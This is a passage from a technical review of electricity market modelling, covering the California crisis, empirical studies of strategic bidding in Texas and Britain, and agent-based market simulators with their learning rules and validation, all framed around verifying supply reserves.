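Late in 2000, some generators evaded the price cap by selling power to third parties at the state border, who sold it back to California above the cap. Traders called this megawatt laundering. The power still reached California, so the practice did not in itself reduce reserve. But a verifier would overstate supply by 500 MW if it listed a 500 MW plant as available in the state and also counted the plant's returning power as an import. Tracing each import to its source plant would fix this, but only if the traders disclosed where they had bought the power.

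The utilities also left some of their demand out of the day-ahead market. *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2001) attributes part of the price gap between the day-ahead and real-time markets to one buyer's attempt to use its market power to push prices down. The cap on real-time prices helped this strategy by limiting what buyers would pay for power they had not bought in advance. By late 2000, so much supply and demand was being traded in the real-time market that the ISO's market monitors considered it a serious threat to reliability. FERC responded with a penalty of $100 per megawatt-hour on buyers who left more than 5 per cent of their consumption to the real-time market.

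A proof that took demand from the day-ahead schedules would have understated it by the amount that buyers had left out. In the three-plant toy system, if the schedules show 900 MW of demand and customers use 1,050 MW, the reserve is 150 MW instead of 300 MW and the rule fails. This is one of the easier problems to fix, because an operator can forecast consumption without asking the utilities. The models in this section treat buyers as passive, and a verifier could not rely on anything that buyers report strategically.

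Other schemes exploited the market rules. Under FERC's soft cap, a seller could charge more than $150 if it showed that its costs were higher, and the price it paid for the power counted as a cost. Joskow describes how a generator could sell to a trader at a high price and the trader could then resell the power to the ISO, which created an incentive to pass power along chains of companies around the western states. The ISO's market monitors suspected that firms with gas subsidiaries were doing something similar with fuel. Enron's lawyers described further schemes in memos that FERC published in 2002, including one that scheduled power in a loop to collect payments for relieving congestion without relieving any.

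False schedules endanger a safety proof only if the verifier relies on them instead of measured flows. The soft cap shows that the set of behaviours a proof allows for can be too narrow. A modeller might well have assumed that no offer could exceed $150, since that was the rule, but in January 2001 the average price was nearly twice that.

The utilities' insolvency would have done the most damage. By mid-December 2000 they were paying almost $400 for power they resold for $65, and by the end of the month they were losing about $50 million a day. In mid-January two of them announced they could not pay their suppliers. Generators began refusing to sell to them, and for a few weeks orders from the Department of Energy and the federal courts forced plants to keep running. The state then started buying power itself and had spent about $8 billion by June.

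Every model described so far assumes that sellers are paid the market price. Suppose a plant's fuel costs $150 for each megawatt-hour and the price is $300. The owner will run it only if the chance of being paid is better than one in two. A higher price normally leads plants to offer more power, but in California each increase pushed the buyers further into debt and made payment less likely. A proof that relied on offers rising with the price would have failed in the weeks when California most needed the power. Refitting the model to earlier bids would not have helped, because the utilities had always paid before.

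A verifier could have ignored motives and allowed for the loss of any 15,000 MW of plant, which would have covered the outages of January 2001 whatever their cause. But no controller could have passed that test for the summer. The ISO's area had about 44,000 MW of plant and could import a little over 10,000 MW, so with 15,000 MW missing it could have supplied only about 39,000 MW. Demand had reached nearly 44,000 MW in August 2000.

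## Do individual firms bid as equilibrium models predict?

A model can match a market's prices and still be wrong about how most firms bid, as long as it is right about the few that usually set the price. A stricter test compares each firm's bid with the most profitable bid it could have made. Economists can seldom run this test because they don't know firms' costs. They usually estimate costs from bids by assuming that firms maximise profit, so they can't use those estimates to check the assumption.

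Texas is an exception. The state's regulator gave researchers each firm's hourly bids from the early years of the balancing market. The researchers also knew which plants were running, how much each could produce, and what each firm had scheduled the day before. They could estimate costs from fuel prices and plant efficiency. The market opened in 2001 and handled only 2 to 5 per cent of the state's power, because firms sold most of their output through private contracts. For each hour, a firm could offer to produce more or less than its schedule, with up to 20 price steps in each direction.

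### Calculating the best bid

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, calculated what each firm should have bid in a given hour. They used rivals' actual offers to draw the firm's residual demand curve and found the most profitable point on it, then repeated this for higher and lower levels of demand. The curve joining these points is the firm's best response.

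Suppose a firm has 400 MW to spare at a marginal cost of $20 and no contracts left to meet. At a price of $20, its rivals would leave 500 MW of demand unserved, and they offer another 50 MW for each extra dollar. The firm's residual demand is then 500 − 50(*P* − 20). By the supply function condition, its best quantity is its margin times the slope of its rivals' offers, or 50(*P* − 20). Residual demand equals this quantity at $25, where the firm sells 250 MW and makes $1,250 an hour. If demand is 200 MW lower, the best price is $23 and the firm sells 150 MW. Both points lie on the schedule *q* = 50(*P* − 20), so the firm can submit that schedule without knowing demand in advance. The schedule reaches the full 400 MW at $28.

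If the firm instead offers only 35 MW, no matter how high the price goes, the price on the first day rises to $29.30 and the firm makes about $326, which is 26 per cent of what it could have made. Hortaçsu and Puller scored real firms the same way, by the share of the possible gain over staying out of the auction that each firm captured.

A real firm's best response also depends on its contracts. Hortaçsu and Puller inferred each firm's contracts from the point where its bid crossed its marginal cost, a method that Sioshansi and Oren avoided. The method works even if a firm chooses the wrong markup, as long as it bids above its marginal cost when selling and below it when buying.

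The best-response calculation also assumes that surprises in rivals' bids shift residual demand sideways without changing its slope. To check whether this assumption drove the results, the researchers tried a crude rule that any firm could have followed, which was to choose the best response to the market's total bids from three days earlier, which the operator had already published. The rule would have earned firms $1,193 an hour on average, compared with $1,204 for the best response with hindsight.

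### Large firms and small firms

The table shows six of the 35 firms that Hortaçsu and Puller studied, on weekday evenings from September 2001 to January 2003. The volumes are averages and count both increases and cuts in output.

| Firm | Share of possible gain captured | Volume under best response (MW) | Actual volume (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 79% | 507 | 431 |
| TXU | 39% | 441 | 133 |
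| Calpine | 37% | 408 | 102 |
| City of Austin | 30% | 271 | 48 |
| Central Power and Light | 8% | 352 | 35 |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 6% | 396 | 12 |

Only Reliant, the second-largest firm, came close to its best response. Twenty-two of the 35 firms captured less than a fifth of the possible gain, and two would have done better by staying out of the market. Most firms bid too steeply, asking too much to produce extra power and offering too little to buy power back and produce less, so they traded very little.

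Sioshansi and Oren reached a similar result with a different method. They covered every hour of 340 days in 2002 and 2003, took contract positions from schedules instead of bids, and divided each firm's actual markup by its optimal markup. A ratio of 1 means the firm chose the optimal markup, and a ratio of 0 means it bid at cost. For extra output, Reliant's ratio was between about 0.9 and 2.2 over most of its bid curve, while the City of Austin's was between about 24 and 34.

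TXU is harder to classify. Sioshansi and Oren say that it and Reliant bid closest to the optimum, but TXU's markups on extra output were mostly 10 to 25 per cent of the optimal ones, which is closer to competitive bidding than to the optimum. Their tests rejected exact optimality for every firm.

Many small firms often offered no extra output. Brazos Electric Power Cooperative offered none in 97 per cent of hours, and Hays Energy offered none in 84 per cent. The rules did not require firms to offer increases, but did require them to offer cuts of at least 15 per cent of their scheduled output. Four firms sometimes met that requirement only nominally, with a single offer at the price floor of −$1,000, which meant they would cut output only if the market paid them $1,000 for each megawatt-hour they did not produce.

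A later study, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019), examined 99 evening auctions from the market's second year. Again, Reliant was the only firm to earn more than half of its potential gain. One small firm had nearly 400 MW available but offered only 35 MW, at relatively high prices.

Firms bid little better after a year of practice. They offered essentially the same amount of capacity in the second year as in the first, and the learning that Hortaçsu and colleagues detected within their six-month sample was too small to matter. Earlier studies found more learning. Hortaçsu and Puller estimated that small firms improved by 10 per cent a year, and Sioshansi and Oren found that Calpine's very high markups came mainly from the first quarter of 2002. Even at 10 per cent a year, a firm capturing 8 per cent of its possible gain would take a long time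 to approach its best response.

### Were the bids really mistakes?

A firm may have good reasons for a bid that looks too steep, such as costs of changing a plant's output that fuel prices don't show. Hortaçsu and colleagues counted only plants that were already running, and chose an hour when most of them were flexible. Industry officials told them that short-notice changes cost little. One medium-sized firm also offered power for about $35 when its marginal cost was $43 and its best response was about $40. Its contracts justified some discount, but hidden costs should have pushed its offer above $40. Larger firms bid better, but they didn't have faster plants that would explain the difference.

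This evidence is strongest for the early evening. Sioshansi and Oren looked at the whole day and found that a firm was less likely to offer extra output when its schedule had just changed, which suggests that limits on how fast plants can ramp had some effect on offers.

Congested power lines are another possible reason. Hortaçsu and colleagues left out congested hours, about a quarter of the total, but firms might still have bid cautiously in the remaining hours because they feared congestion. That could explain steep bids in areas that import power, but some firms in exporting areas also bid too steeply.

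Collusion is unlikely because many of the small firms earned nothing from the auction, so the large firms would have had to pay them secretly to stay out. Sioshansi and Oren add that the three largest firms often supplied over 60 per cent of the balancing offers, so a small firm that asked too high a price mostly lost sales without affecting the market price.

Firms might also have held back capacity to sell as reserve. This could account for some of the missing offers, but the firms had much more spare capacity than the operator bought as reserve, and the reserve price was below $20 per megawatt in 95 per cent of intervals.

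The most likely explanation is that small firms paid little attention to the balancing market. When the researchers visited some of the firms in 2004, the larger ones had trading floors, specialised software and several employees with doctorates. The smaller ones relied on staff who knew more about running plants than about trading. Some firms also had other priorities, such as supplying their own city's residents or running a factory that produced electricity as a by-product.

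Whether this was a mistake depends on the cost of bidding better. Hortaçsu and Puller thought the fixed cost of a sophisticated trading operation could justify the small firms' behaviour. The 2019 study estimated that firms would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more by playing best responses than by staying out, which looks like enough to pay for a trading desk. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one evening hour to the whole year.

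### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Equilibrium models assume that firms predict their rivals' behavior correctly and make their best response to it. Hortaçsu and colleagues kept the best responses but allowed the predictions to be wrong. They used a cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong had developed to explain how people play strategic games. A level 0 firm doesn't think about its rivals. A level 1 firm assumes that all its rivals are at level 0 and makes its best response to them. A level 2 firm assumes that its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on.

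In their version, a level 0 firm covers its contracts and offers nothing more at any price. Suppose three firms have no contracts and a marginal cost of $20, and other suppliers offer 10 MW more for each extra dollar. A level 1 firm assumes both rivals are at level 0 and will offer nothing, so it responds only to the other suppliers and offers 10 MW for each dollar above $20. A level 2 firm that thinks each rival is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1 expects the two together to add 10 MW per dollar to the other suppliers' 10, so it offers 20 MW for each dollar above $20. At $25, firms at levels 0, 1 and 2 would offer 0, 50 and 100 MW, although their plants and costs are identical.

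To estimate the model, the researchers selected 12 firms with 66 per cent of the state's capacity. They calculated what each firm would have bid in every auction at each level from 0 to 20. They assumed that a firm's level follows a Poisson distribution whose mean depends on the firm's size. They then chose the relationship between size and level that brought the predicted bids closest to the real ones, giving most weight to prices near the market price. Larger firms were at higher levels. The smallest had about a 50 per cent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 per cent chance of being at level 1.

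They chose this level 0 partly because the worst-performing firms bid that way. If level 0 instead meant offering all power at cost, the least sophisticated firms would offer the most. The Texan data rule this out, but a modeller without past bids would have to guess how unsophisticated firms bid.

Texas lost about 2,300 MW of nuclear output from 2 October to 27 November 2002, which provided a test of strategic bidding. During the outage, each firm's rivals could add less power when the price rose, so a strategic firm should have made its own bids steeper, offering less extra power for each extra dollar. The three largest firms did this, offering about 73 MW more per extra dollar near the market price before the outage and about 26 MW more during it. Changes in their own costs explain part of the drop, but a fall of 19 to 31 MW remains after allowing for them. The three smallest firms offered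 about 1.3 MW more per extra dollar throughout.

The researchers then refitted the model without the outage auctions and used it to predict each firm's profit in those auctions. Its predictions explained 56 per cent of the variation in actual profits, compared with 25 per cent for predictions that assumed every firm made its best response.

This is good evidence that the cognitive hierarchy describes these firms better than perfect bidding does, especially since the model distinguished firms' levels by size alone. However, the task was easier than forecasting, because the refitted model had data from both before and after the outage, and the method infers contract positions from the firms' own bids. Predicting a firm's profit is also different from predicting how much capacity it offers, since a firm that earns almost nothing might have offered a little power at a high price or none at all.

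### Capacity that nobody offered

The small firms' errors are dangerous for a safety proof because they lead an equilibrium model to overstate the power on offer. Such a model would predict that the firm with nearly 400 MW available would offer it at a few dollars above cost. It would therefore include about 365 MW that the firm did not offer, equal to 40 per cent of the average volume the market traded at that time of day. The plants were running, so an operator with the authority to order the power might have obtained it, but a controller that could use only the offers could not.

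The problem would have been hard to detect from prices. Sioshansi and Oren cite a study by Niu in which a linear supply function model came within 3.9 per cent, on average, of the actual price of extra output. Niu modelled the four largest firms individually and combined all the others into one. Large firms usually set the price, so the model could predict it accurately without being right about the other firms.

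Sioshansi and Oren also tested a full equilibrium model of TXU, Reliant and Calpine, taking the other firms' actual bids as given. They could not reject the model, but their estimates were very imprecise. Halfway along the bid curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of actual to equilibrium markup ran from about −4 to 5. They also set each firm's capacity to the quantity it had actually offered, because their engineering data left out reserve commitments and ramping limits. This was reasonable in a study of markups, but it made the quantity that a verifier most needs to predict an input to the model.

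The nuclear outage shows why these gaps matter when supply is short. After the state lost 2,300 MW, the largest firms offered less extra power per dollar, as the theory predicts, and the smallest firms did not make up the difference. A verifier could allow for the gaps these studies measured, but later gaps might be larger. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that firms whose trading staff had studied economics, business or finance tended to be at higher levels of strategic thinking. A small firm's bids could therefore change when it hires a new trader, even if its plants stay the same.

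### Taking turns to set the price

British bids also depart from the standard supply function models, which generally predict that every large firm will ask for more than its costs. Crawford, Crespo and Tauchen (2007), in *Bidding asymmetries in multi-unit auctions*, argue that when firms know demand and each other's costs, only the firm that sets the price has a reason to bid above its costs.

Suppose two firms each sell 900 MW at $50. If the first asks a very high price for its last 100 MW, more expensive plants replace it and the price rises to $60. The first firm gains $10 on each of its remaining 800 MW but loses its profit on the other 100. If its rival supplies the missing power, the rival gains $10 on each of its 900 MW and also sells another 100. Each firm would therefore rather the other raised the price. In the resulting equilibrium, one firm does so and the other bids as if it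 were competitive.

Wolfram, in *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction* (1998), had already found evidence of strategic bidding in England and Wales. To test for the asymmetry, Crawford and colleagues used bids for individual generating units from 1993 to 1995. They estimated how likely each firm was to set the price at peak demand, given its plants and costs. They then examined how each unit's markup depended on that probability and on how much of its owner's capacity was cheaper to run than that unit, because a firm with more cheap power to sell gains more from a higher price.

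Cheaper capacity raised markups much more for price-setting firms than for the others, as the theory predicts. On 28 November 1993, for example, National Power set most of the peak prices and bid well above cost for units just below peak demand. PowerGen did the same on 19 October 1995. However, firms that didn't set the price also bid above cost. One reason may be that each bid applied for the whole day, so a firm could not be sure in advance when it would set the price.

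The theory allows any of the firms to be the price-setter and doesn't predict which one will. Firms with more capacity below peak demand were more likely to set the price, but the statistical model left much of the variation unexplained. Which firm sets the price matters on a network because that firm's expensive units stand idle, and a full power line may keep their spare capacity from reaching the customers who need it.

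Bidding in some auctions is more predictable. *Strategic bidding in multi‐unit auctions with capacity constrained bidders* (Schwenen, 2015) found that auction models could predict bidding in New York's capacity market between 2003 and 2008, when bidders had limited capacity. This is encouraging for modeling tight conditions, when many firms are near their limits. But a capacity market pays firms for having plants, so predicting its bids differs from predicting what those plants will offer in a particular hour.

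### Offers of reserve

Most of this evidence concerns energy bids, but a reserve rule depends on what firms offer as reserve. *An empirical analysis of supply offers in the ERCOT operating reserves markets* (Noll, Mann and Levin, 2025) examined those offers in Texas. Reserve became more expensive on summer afternoons, as economic theory suggests it should, whereas models of electricity markets typically assume that reserve offers stay the same over time. Offer patterns also differed greatly between owners, and offers from batteries tended to have very low prices.

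The finding supports the theory's account of how offers change but contradicts the common simplification that offers are constant. A model with constant offers would underestimate the price of reserve on summer afternoons. Because owners differ, a verifier also could not safely estimate one firm's offers from the market average.

Texas has since changed the auction. According to a presentation from ESIG (2026), the operator now prices energy and reserve together every five minutes and decides whether each available megawatt is worth more as one or the other. A firm's best response therefore depends on both markets, so the markups that researchers measured in 2001 to 2003 no longer apply directly. The new design also allows virtual offers of reserve, which need no plant behind them, and a verifier would have to separate these from offers of real capacity.

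## How do agent-based market simulators generate bids?

In an agent-based simulator, the modeller writes a learning rule for each simulated firm, or agent, and gets the bids by running the market many times. This method doesn't need the equilibrium model's assumption that every firm finds its best response. Because of that assumption, an equilibrium model would have predicted more power from many small Texan firms than they offered.

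### One simulated day

*The AMES Wholesale Power Market Test Bed* (Li and Tesfatsion, 2009) describes the daily cycle of AMES, an open-source simulator from Iowa State University. Each generating company has a fixed list of possible offers and a probability of choosing each one. Every morning the company draws an offer from the list and submits it for all 24 hours of the next day. The offer is a straight line of price against quantity, up to a stated capacity. A company may overstate its costs or understate its capacity, but not the reverse.

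The simulated operator then clears the market by finding the cheapest way to meet each hour's demand without overloading a line, using simplified power-flow equations. This gives each plant's output and a price at each node (a point where power enters or leaves the network). Prices differ between nodes when a line is full. Each company's profit, π, is what it earns at its node's price minus the cost of producing its power. The company raises the probability of making the same offer again if the day's profit was relatively good, and lowers it if the profit was poor.

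The modeller must decide what the agents observe. An AMES company learns only from its own earnings, so it can't learn to ask for a higher price on days when supply is tight. ASSUME's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, part of the manual for a newer German simulator, describes power plants that also receive price and demand forecasts for the hours ahead. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), agents see the price at every node after each round and keep a limited record of past rounds.

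The modeller also decides which bids companies can make. Li and Tesfatsion call the list of possible bids a critical choice, because it should cover a wide range without becoming too long to compute with. In their experiments, companies could raise their prices but not withhold capacity.

The bids also depend on who counts as an agent. *Green power grids* (2015) simulates a balancing market with one agent for each conventional plant, because information on who controlled which plant was missing. A company with ten plants might hold one back to raise the price that the other nine receive, but ten separate agents would not have this motive.

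To clear the market and calculate profits, the modeller needs the pricing rule, the network, the costs, and any contracts or penalties. The 2009 version of AMES has no plant failures or forecast errors. It also lets companies go into debt without consequence, so it couldn't reproduce the weeks in California when generators refused to sell to insolvent utilities.

Finally, the modeller chooses how the agents learn and when the run ends. AMES can stop after a fixed number of days, or once offers, the probabilities assigned to them, or earnings stabilise. But offers can stabilise without being the most profitable ones.

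### Three learning rules

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev based their learning rule on experiments with human subjects. *Market Power and Efficiency in a Computational Electricity Market* (Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion, 2001) applied a modified version to a simulated electricity auction. Each possible bid has a score, called its propensity, and the probability of choosing a bid is its propensity divided by the sum of them all. After each round, the agent updates the propensity *s* of every bid:

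chosen bid: new *s* = (1 − *r*) × *s* + (1 − *e*) × π

every other bid: new *s* = (1 − *r*) × *s* + *e* × *s* / (*N* − 1)

Here *r* sets how fast old results fade, *e* sets how much the agent experiments, and *N* is the number of possible bids.

Suppose a generator has a 100 MW plant with a marginal cost of €50. It can offer its power at cost, at a 20 per cent markup or at a 50 per cent markup. All three propensities start at 10, so each bid has a one-in-three chance. The generator draws the 20 per cent markup, and the operator accepts 80 MW at €60. The profit is €800, which the model counts as 8, in hundreds of euros. With *r* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.2, the new propensities are

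20 per cent markup: 0.9 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 15.4

each of the others: 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 / 2 = 10

The 20 per cent markup now has a probability of 15.4 / 35.4, or about 44 per cent, and the others have 28 per cent each.

This result depends heavily on the starting values. If the propensities start at 1, the value used in *Green power grids*, the same profit raises the probability to 78 per cent. If they start at 100, the probability falls slightly, to 32.5 per cent, because a profit of 8 is small by comparison. The unit of profit also matters, because with starting values of 10 and profit counted in single euros, one profitable day would raise the probability to 97 per cent.

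The modification deals with days when a bid earns nothing. Under the original rule, a zero profit shrinks all the propensities by the same proportion and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the agent learns nothing from pricing itself out of the market. Under the modified rule, the failed bid's probability in the example would fall from 33 to 31 per cent. AMES uses another variant, which calculates probabilities from exponentials of the propensities and so still works when a company makes a loss.

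Q-learning can also take account of the situation in which the agent bids. It keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of what each bid *a* is worth in each state *s*, such as "demand is high", and updates one entry at a time:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, γ is the weight on future profits, and the maximum is the estimated value of the best bid in the next state, *s*′. For example, if α = 0.1, γ = 0.5, the old estimate is 5, the profit is 8 and the best next bid is worth 6, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.5 × 6 − 5) = 5.6. The agent usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one in case it is better.

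A Q-learning agent can therefore bid differently in a shortage, but only if it has been trained on enough shortages. If supply is short in one hour in a thousand, a simulated year contains about nine shortage hours, which gives an agent choosing among three markups about three hours to try each. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future profits, three updates move an estimate only 27 per cent of the way from its starting value to the true profit. The agent's bids in a shortage would still depend mostly on the starting values the modeller chose. Simulating more years or adding more shortages would help, provided the modeller notices the problem.

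Tables also become unmanageable when bids are detailed. An offer with ten steps and ten possible price levels can take 92,378 forms, even if the price may never fall from one step to the next. Policy-gradient methods replace the table with a neural network, called the actor, which turns observations into a bid or a probability distribution over bids. The ASSUME manual gives the basic formula for training it:

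∇*J*(θ) = E[∇ log *p*(*a* | *s*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *J* is the expected reward and *p*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of making bid *a* in state *s*. Moving the weights in this direction makes valuable bids more likely. Many versions replace *Q* with how much better a bid did than expected.

Suppose the actor draws its price from a bell curve with a mean of €60 and a standard deviation of €5. It draws €65 and earns 8 more than expected. The gradient for the mean is (65 − 60) / 5² = 0.2, so with a step size of 0.5 the mean rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = €0.80. If the bid had earned 8 less than expected, the mean would have fallen by €0.80.

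ASSUME uses a related method, in which the actor outputs a single bid and the program adds random noise to it during training. A second network, the critic, estimates how good each bid is. When many agents learn at once, each agent's rivals keep changing how they bid, so the mathematical guarantees for a single learner no longer apply. ASSUME therefore trains each critic on every agent's bids, while each actor receives only its own observations. This makes learning more stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the bids will settle, or that they will settle at the same values if the modeller runs the program again.

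### Four simulators

Sun and Tesfatsion (2007) developed AMES to test the efficiency and reliability of a market design that the US federal regulator had proposed. In its five-node example, one transmission line is full in every hour. When companies offer power at cost, prices at two nodes roughly double between hours 16 and 17. After the companies have learned for 50 days, off-peak prices are higher at every node and prices around the peak are more volatile, although the companies never communicate. The program reached version 5.0 in 2020, according to Battula and Tesfatsion's *AMES V5.0*.

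Argonne National Laboratory built EMCAS, a much larger project, to study what would happen as American states opened their electricity markets. It clears the market once on forecasts and again after random plant failures and changes in the weather. *Agent-Based Modeling of Electric Power Markets* (Macal, Thimmapuram and colleagues, 2014) describes a model of Illinois with 1,908 nodes, 2,522 lines and 20 generating companies. The state's regulator heard the results in public hearings.

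In one experiment, Macal and colleagues raised one company's offers in steps, up to 650 per cent above cost. On the day of highest demand, the company's profit fell as the markup rose to 150 per cent, because other plants took its sales. From 200 per cent, its profit grew rapidly, because full transmission lines kept cheaper power out and customers needed some of its output. An agent that started at cost and tried only slightly higher prices would have stopped before reaching the profitable markups. The range of prices that agents try can therefore affect whether a simulation detects market power.

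EMCAS has probably had little development lately. EnergyPLAN's *EMCAS* page gives its version as 2.6, and Argonne National Laboratory's software record lists it for Windows XP.

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's PowerACE simulates further into the future than the other simulators, up to 2050. It models the day-ahead market hour by hour and lets companies decide each year which plants to build. *Current state and future plans in PowerACE* (Schuhmacher, Jahnke and colleagues) lists among its outputs the expected hours of lost load, a standard measure of how often supply will fall short. However, *ASSUME* (Harder, Miskiw and colleagues, 2025) notes that simulators such as PowerACE often rely on fixed bidding rules. With fixed rules, an estimate of lost load leaves out shortages that firms might cause by learning to withhold power. *PowerACE* (Weiskopf, Stelzer and colleagues) lists reinforcement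 learning among the features in development.

ASSUME already has learning agents, and Harder and colleagues designed it to study how firms might respond to new market rules. It is also the most actively developed of the four. According to its *Release Notes*, a December 2025 version added a new method for clearing a market node by node and a Cournot-style strategy for companies with several plants. Version 0.6.0, released in March 2026, corrected an error in the order of the training data that would have compromised learning among very different plants since the previous release. A proof that relied on the earlier agents would have inherited this error. Harder and colleagues state that ASSUME is a research tool with no formal guarantee of correctness and is not meant for safety-critical systems.

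| Simulator | Network | Bid format | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (2009 version) | Test cases with 5 and 30 nodes | One straight line a day, with a capacity limit | A few generating companies |
| EMCAS (Illinois model) | 1,908 nodes, 2,522 lines | Hourly prices and quantities | 20 generating companies |
| PowerACE | Market areas with limited trade between them; can link to a power-flow model | Hourly bids, including complex ones | Depends on the areas modelled |
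| ASSUME | Zones or nodes | One or two prices per plant for learning agents; blocks and linked bids for others | More than 150 learning agents |

### How the coding of a bid changes the result

ASSUME's bids have one or two prices per plant, which makes them much simpler than the multi-step offers that many real firms submit, as in Texas. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026) lists twelve earlier learning studies, of which only three let agents submit offers with several steps. In the others, agents scaled a whole cost curve up or down, or named a single price.

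Multi-step offers are awkward for a neural network because the price usually has to rise, or at least not fall, from one step to the next. A network with three outputs might produce €80, €50 and €60, which is not a legal offer. Programmers usually repair the numbers before sending them to the market, in one of three ways:

- Sorting puts them in order: €50, €60, €80.
- Clipping raises any price that is below the previous one: €80, €80, €80.
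- Projection finds the nearest legal offer: €63.33 for all three steps.

The market then responds to the repaired bid, but the learning rule adjusts the network as if it had submitted the original numbers. After sorting, the €80 applies to the last block of power, but the learning rule attributes its effect to the network's first output. Ten different prices can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, all of which produce the same sorted offer. After clipping, changing the second output from €50 to €55 has no effect on the offer, so the agent can't learn whether the change was an improvement. Projection has a similar problem, since outputs of €70, €60 and €60 would also have become €63.33 for all three steps.

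Xu and colleagues avoid the repair by having the network produce two lists of positive numbers that always make a legal offer. The first list, *r*, divides the plant's capacity into blocks. The second, *w*, sets how much the price rises at each step. For a plant of capacity *K* and a market with a price floor of zero, the size and price of block *i* are

size = *K* × *r*ᵢ / (sum of all *r*)

price = cap × (1 − e^−(*w*₁ + … + *w*ᵢ))

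For a 400 MW plant and a €1,000 cap, *r* values of 2, 1 and 1 give blocks of 200, 100 and 100 MW. If the *w* values are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10, the prices are about €49, €68 and €156. A small change in any *w* now changes the offer slightly. Different lists give different offers, unless they differ only in that every *r* is multiplied by the same number.

The test used a market where the best possible profit could be calculated. One learning generator faced a rival that always offered ten blocks of 100 MW at prices from 20 to 65 yuan, while demand rose and fell over the day. The test compared the new method with sorting, clipping and projection, using the same learning algorithm for all four. By the end of training, the generator earned 3.26 per cent less than the best possible profit with the new method, 31 per cent less with sorting, 32 per cent less with clipping and 33 per cent less with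 projection.

Without that benchmark, the older methods' errors would have been hard to detect. Their profits rose quickly and then levelled off, which a researcher could easily take as a sign that the agent had finished learning. Xu and colleagues call this spurious convergence. The same plateau could also trigger a rule that automatically stops the run when profits settle.

The new method's agent could choose the size of each block, while the other three had fixed blocks of equal size, so some of its advantage may come from this extra freedom. A second experiment with apparently the same set-up gave a gap of 4.25 per cent, so the second decimal place in 3.26 means little. But the difference from 31 per cent is large, and the explanation for it is convincing. A modeller could easily mistake a flaw in the code for a feature of the market.

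Two features of the new method limit its use for studying reserve. The block sizes always add up to the plant's full capacity, so an agent can ask a very high price for its last 150 MW but can't withhold it. The prices of the upper blocks also kept fluctuating late in training. Xu and colleagues explain that these blocks seldom affected the market result, so the agent got little feedback on them. An agent can therefore earn close to the maximum profit while the prices of its spare capacity, which an operator would call on in a shortage, remain partly arbitrary.

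### What the modeller can add, and has to decide

A simulator can include much that standard equilibrium models leave out. One agent can be a skilled trader while another, like many small Texan firms, offers little or nothing. Plants can fail at random, take hours to start and change their output slowly. Markets can run in sequence, with agents adjusting their bids in each. *Ancillary Services Acquisition Model* (Glismann, 2021) links the day-ahead and intraday markets to the imbalance market and to the operator's orders to relieve congested lines. Such a model could represent the price gap that tempted German traders in June 2019.

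A simulator also produces a path over time, including the period before bids settle, which an equilibrium model leaves out. Simulated firms can all make the same mistake. Harder and colleagues describe storage operators that followed the same fixed strategy with similar price forecasts, so together they moved the price against themselves and lost money. Agents that used reinforcement learning developed different strategies and made a profit.

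This freedom requires many assumptions. Macal and colleagues easily convinced officials that a model with adaptive agents could be useful, but found it much harder to justify what the agents did. Officials kept asking whether the model included all the relevant strategies and why different agents had different strategies. An equilibrium model is often wrong about firms, but its best-response assumption leaves modelers less to adjust. A simulator with only five uncertain settings and three plausible values for each has 243 versions. As with the two models of German prices, several versions may match past prices about equally well but behave differently in a shortage.

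Agents can't make a bid that the bid format rules out, however many times the simulation runs. Agents using Xu and colleagues' bid format could never make the 250 MW offer that broke the reserve rule in the toy system, and neither could the companies in Li and Tesfatsion's experiments.

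## Have agent-based simulators been validated against real markets?

A simulator will produce bids with any learning rule and starting values, so someone has to check whether real firms would bid that way. The four main checks provide different kinds of evidence.

Researchers most often test these simulators by feeding in past fuel costs, demand and plant data and comparing the simulated prices with the actual ones. A close match shows that the model as a whole can produce realistic prices, but it is weak evidence that the simulated bids are realistic, since most bids never set the price. The evidence is weaker still if only average prices are compared. *ElecSim* (2019), for example, simulated an average British price of £57.52 for 2018, 3 pence above the actual £57.49. The averages could match this closely even if the simulated price was very wrong in every hour.

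Comparing each simulated firm's offers with the real firm's is more useful to a verifier, because reserve depends on offers, but it requires bid data like the Texas regulator's. Researchers can also fit the model to some of the data and test its predictions on the rest. This shows whether they have merely tuned the model to the prices they had, though only for conditions like those in the data. Finally, they can compare the simulation with a theoretical equilibrium. A match shows that the agents have learned to pursue profit competently in the simulated market, but not that real firms do the same, because the comparison uses no data on real firms' bids.

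### German and New Zealand prices

Qussous and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Power Market Dynamics by Reflecting Market Interrelations and Flexibility-Oriented Bidding Strategies*, simulated German day-ahead prices from 2016 to 2019 with a mean absolute error of €7.89 per megawatt-hour and a root mean square error of €11.21. The annual mean absolute error ranged from €6.54 in 2016 to €9.44 in 2017. Watermeyer, Möbius and colleagues (2023), in *A hybrid model for day-ahead electricity price forecasting*, consider the 2022 model the most accurate of those that calculate short-term prices from power plants and costs.

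Agents in this model follow fixed bidding rules and don't learn, so these figures can't be carried over to the learning agents in ASSUME, which Qussous later helped to develop. PowerACE, which has also relied on fixed rules, is harder to judge. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) reports that it "achieves realistic prices" but gives no error figure that a verifier could use.

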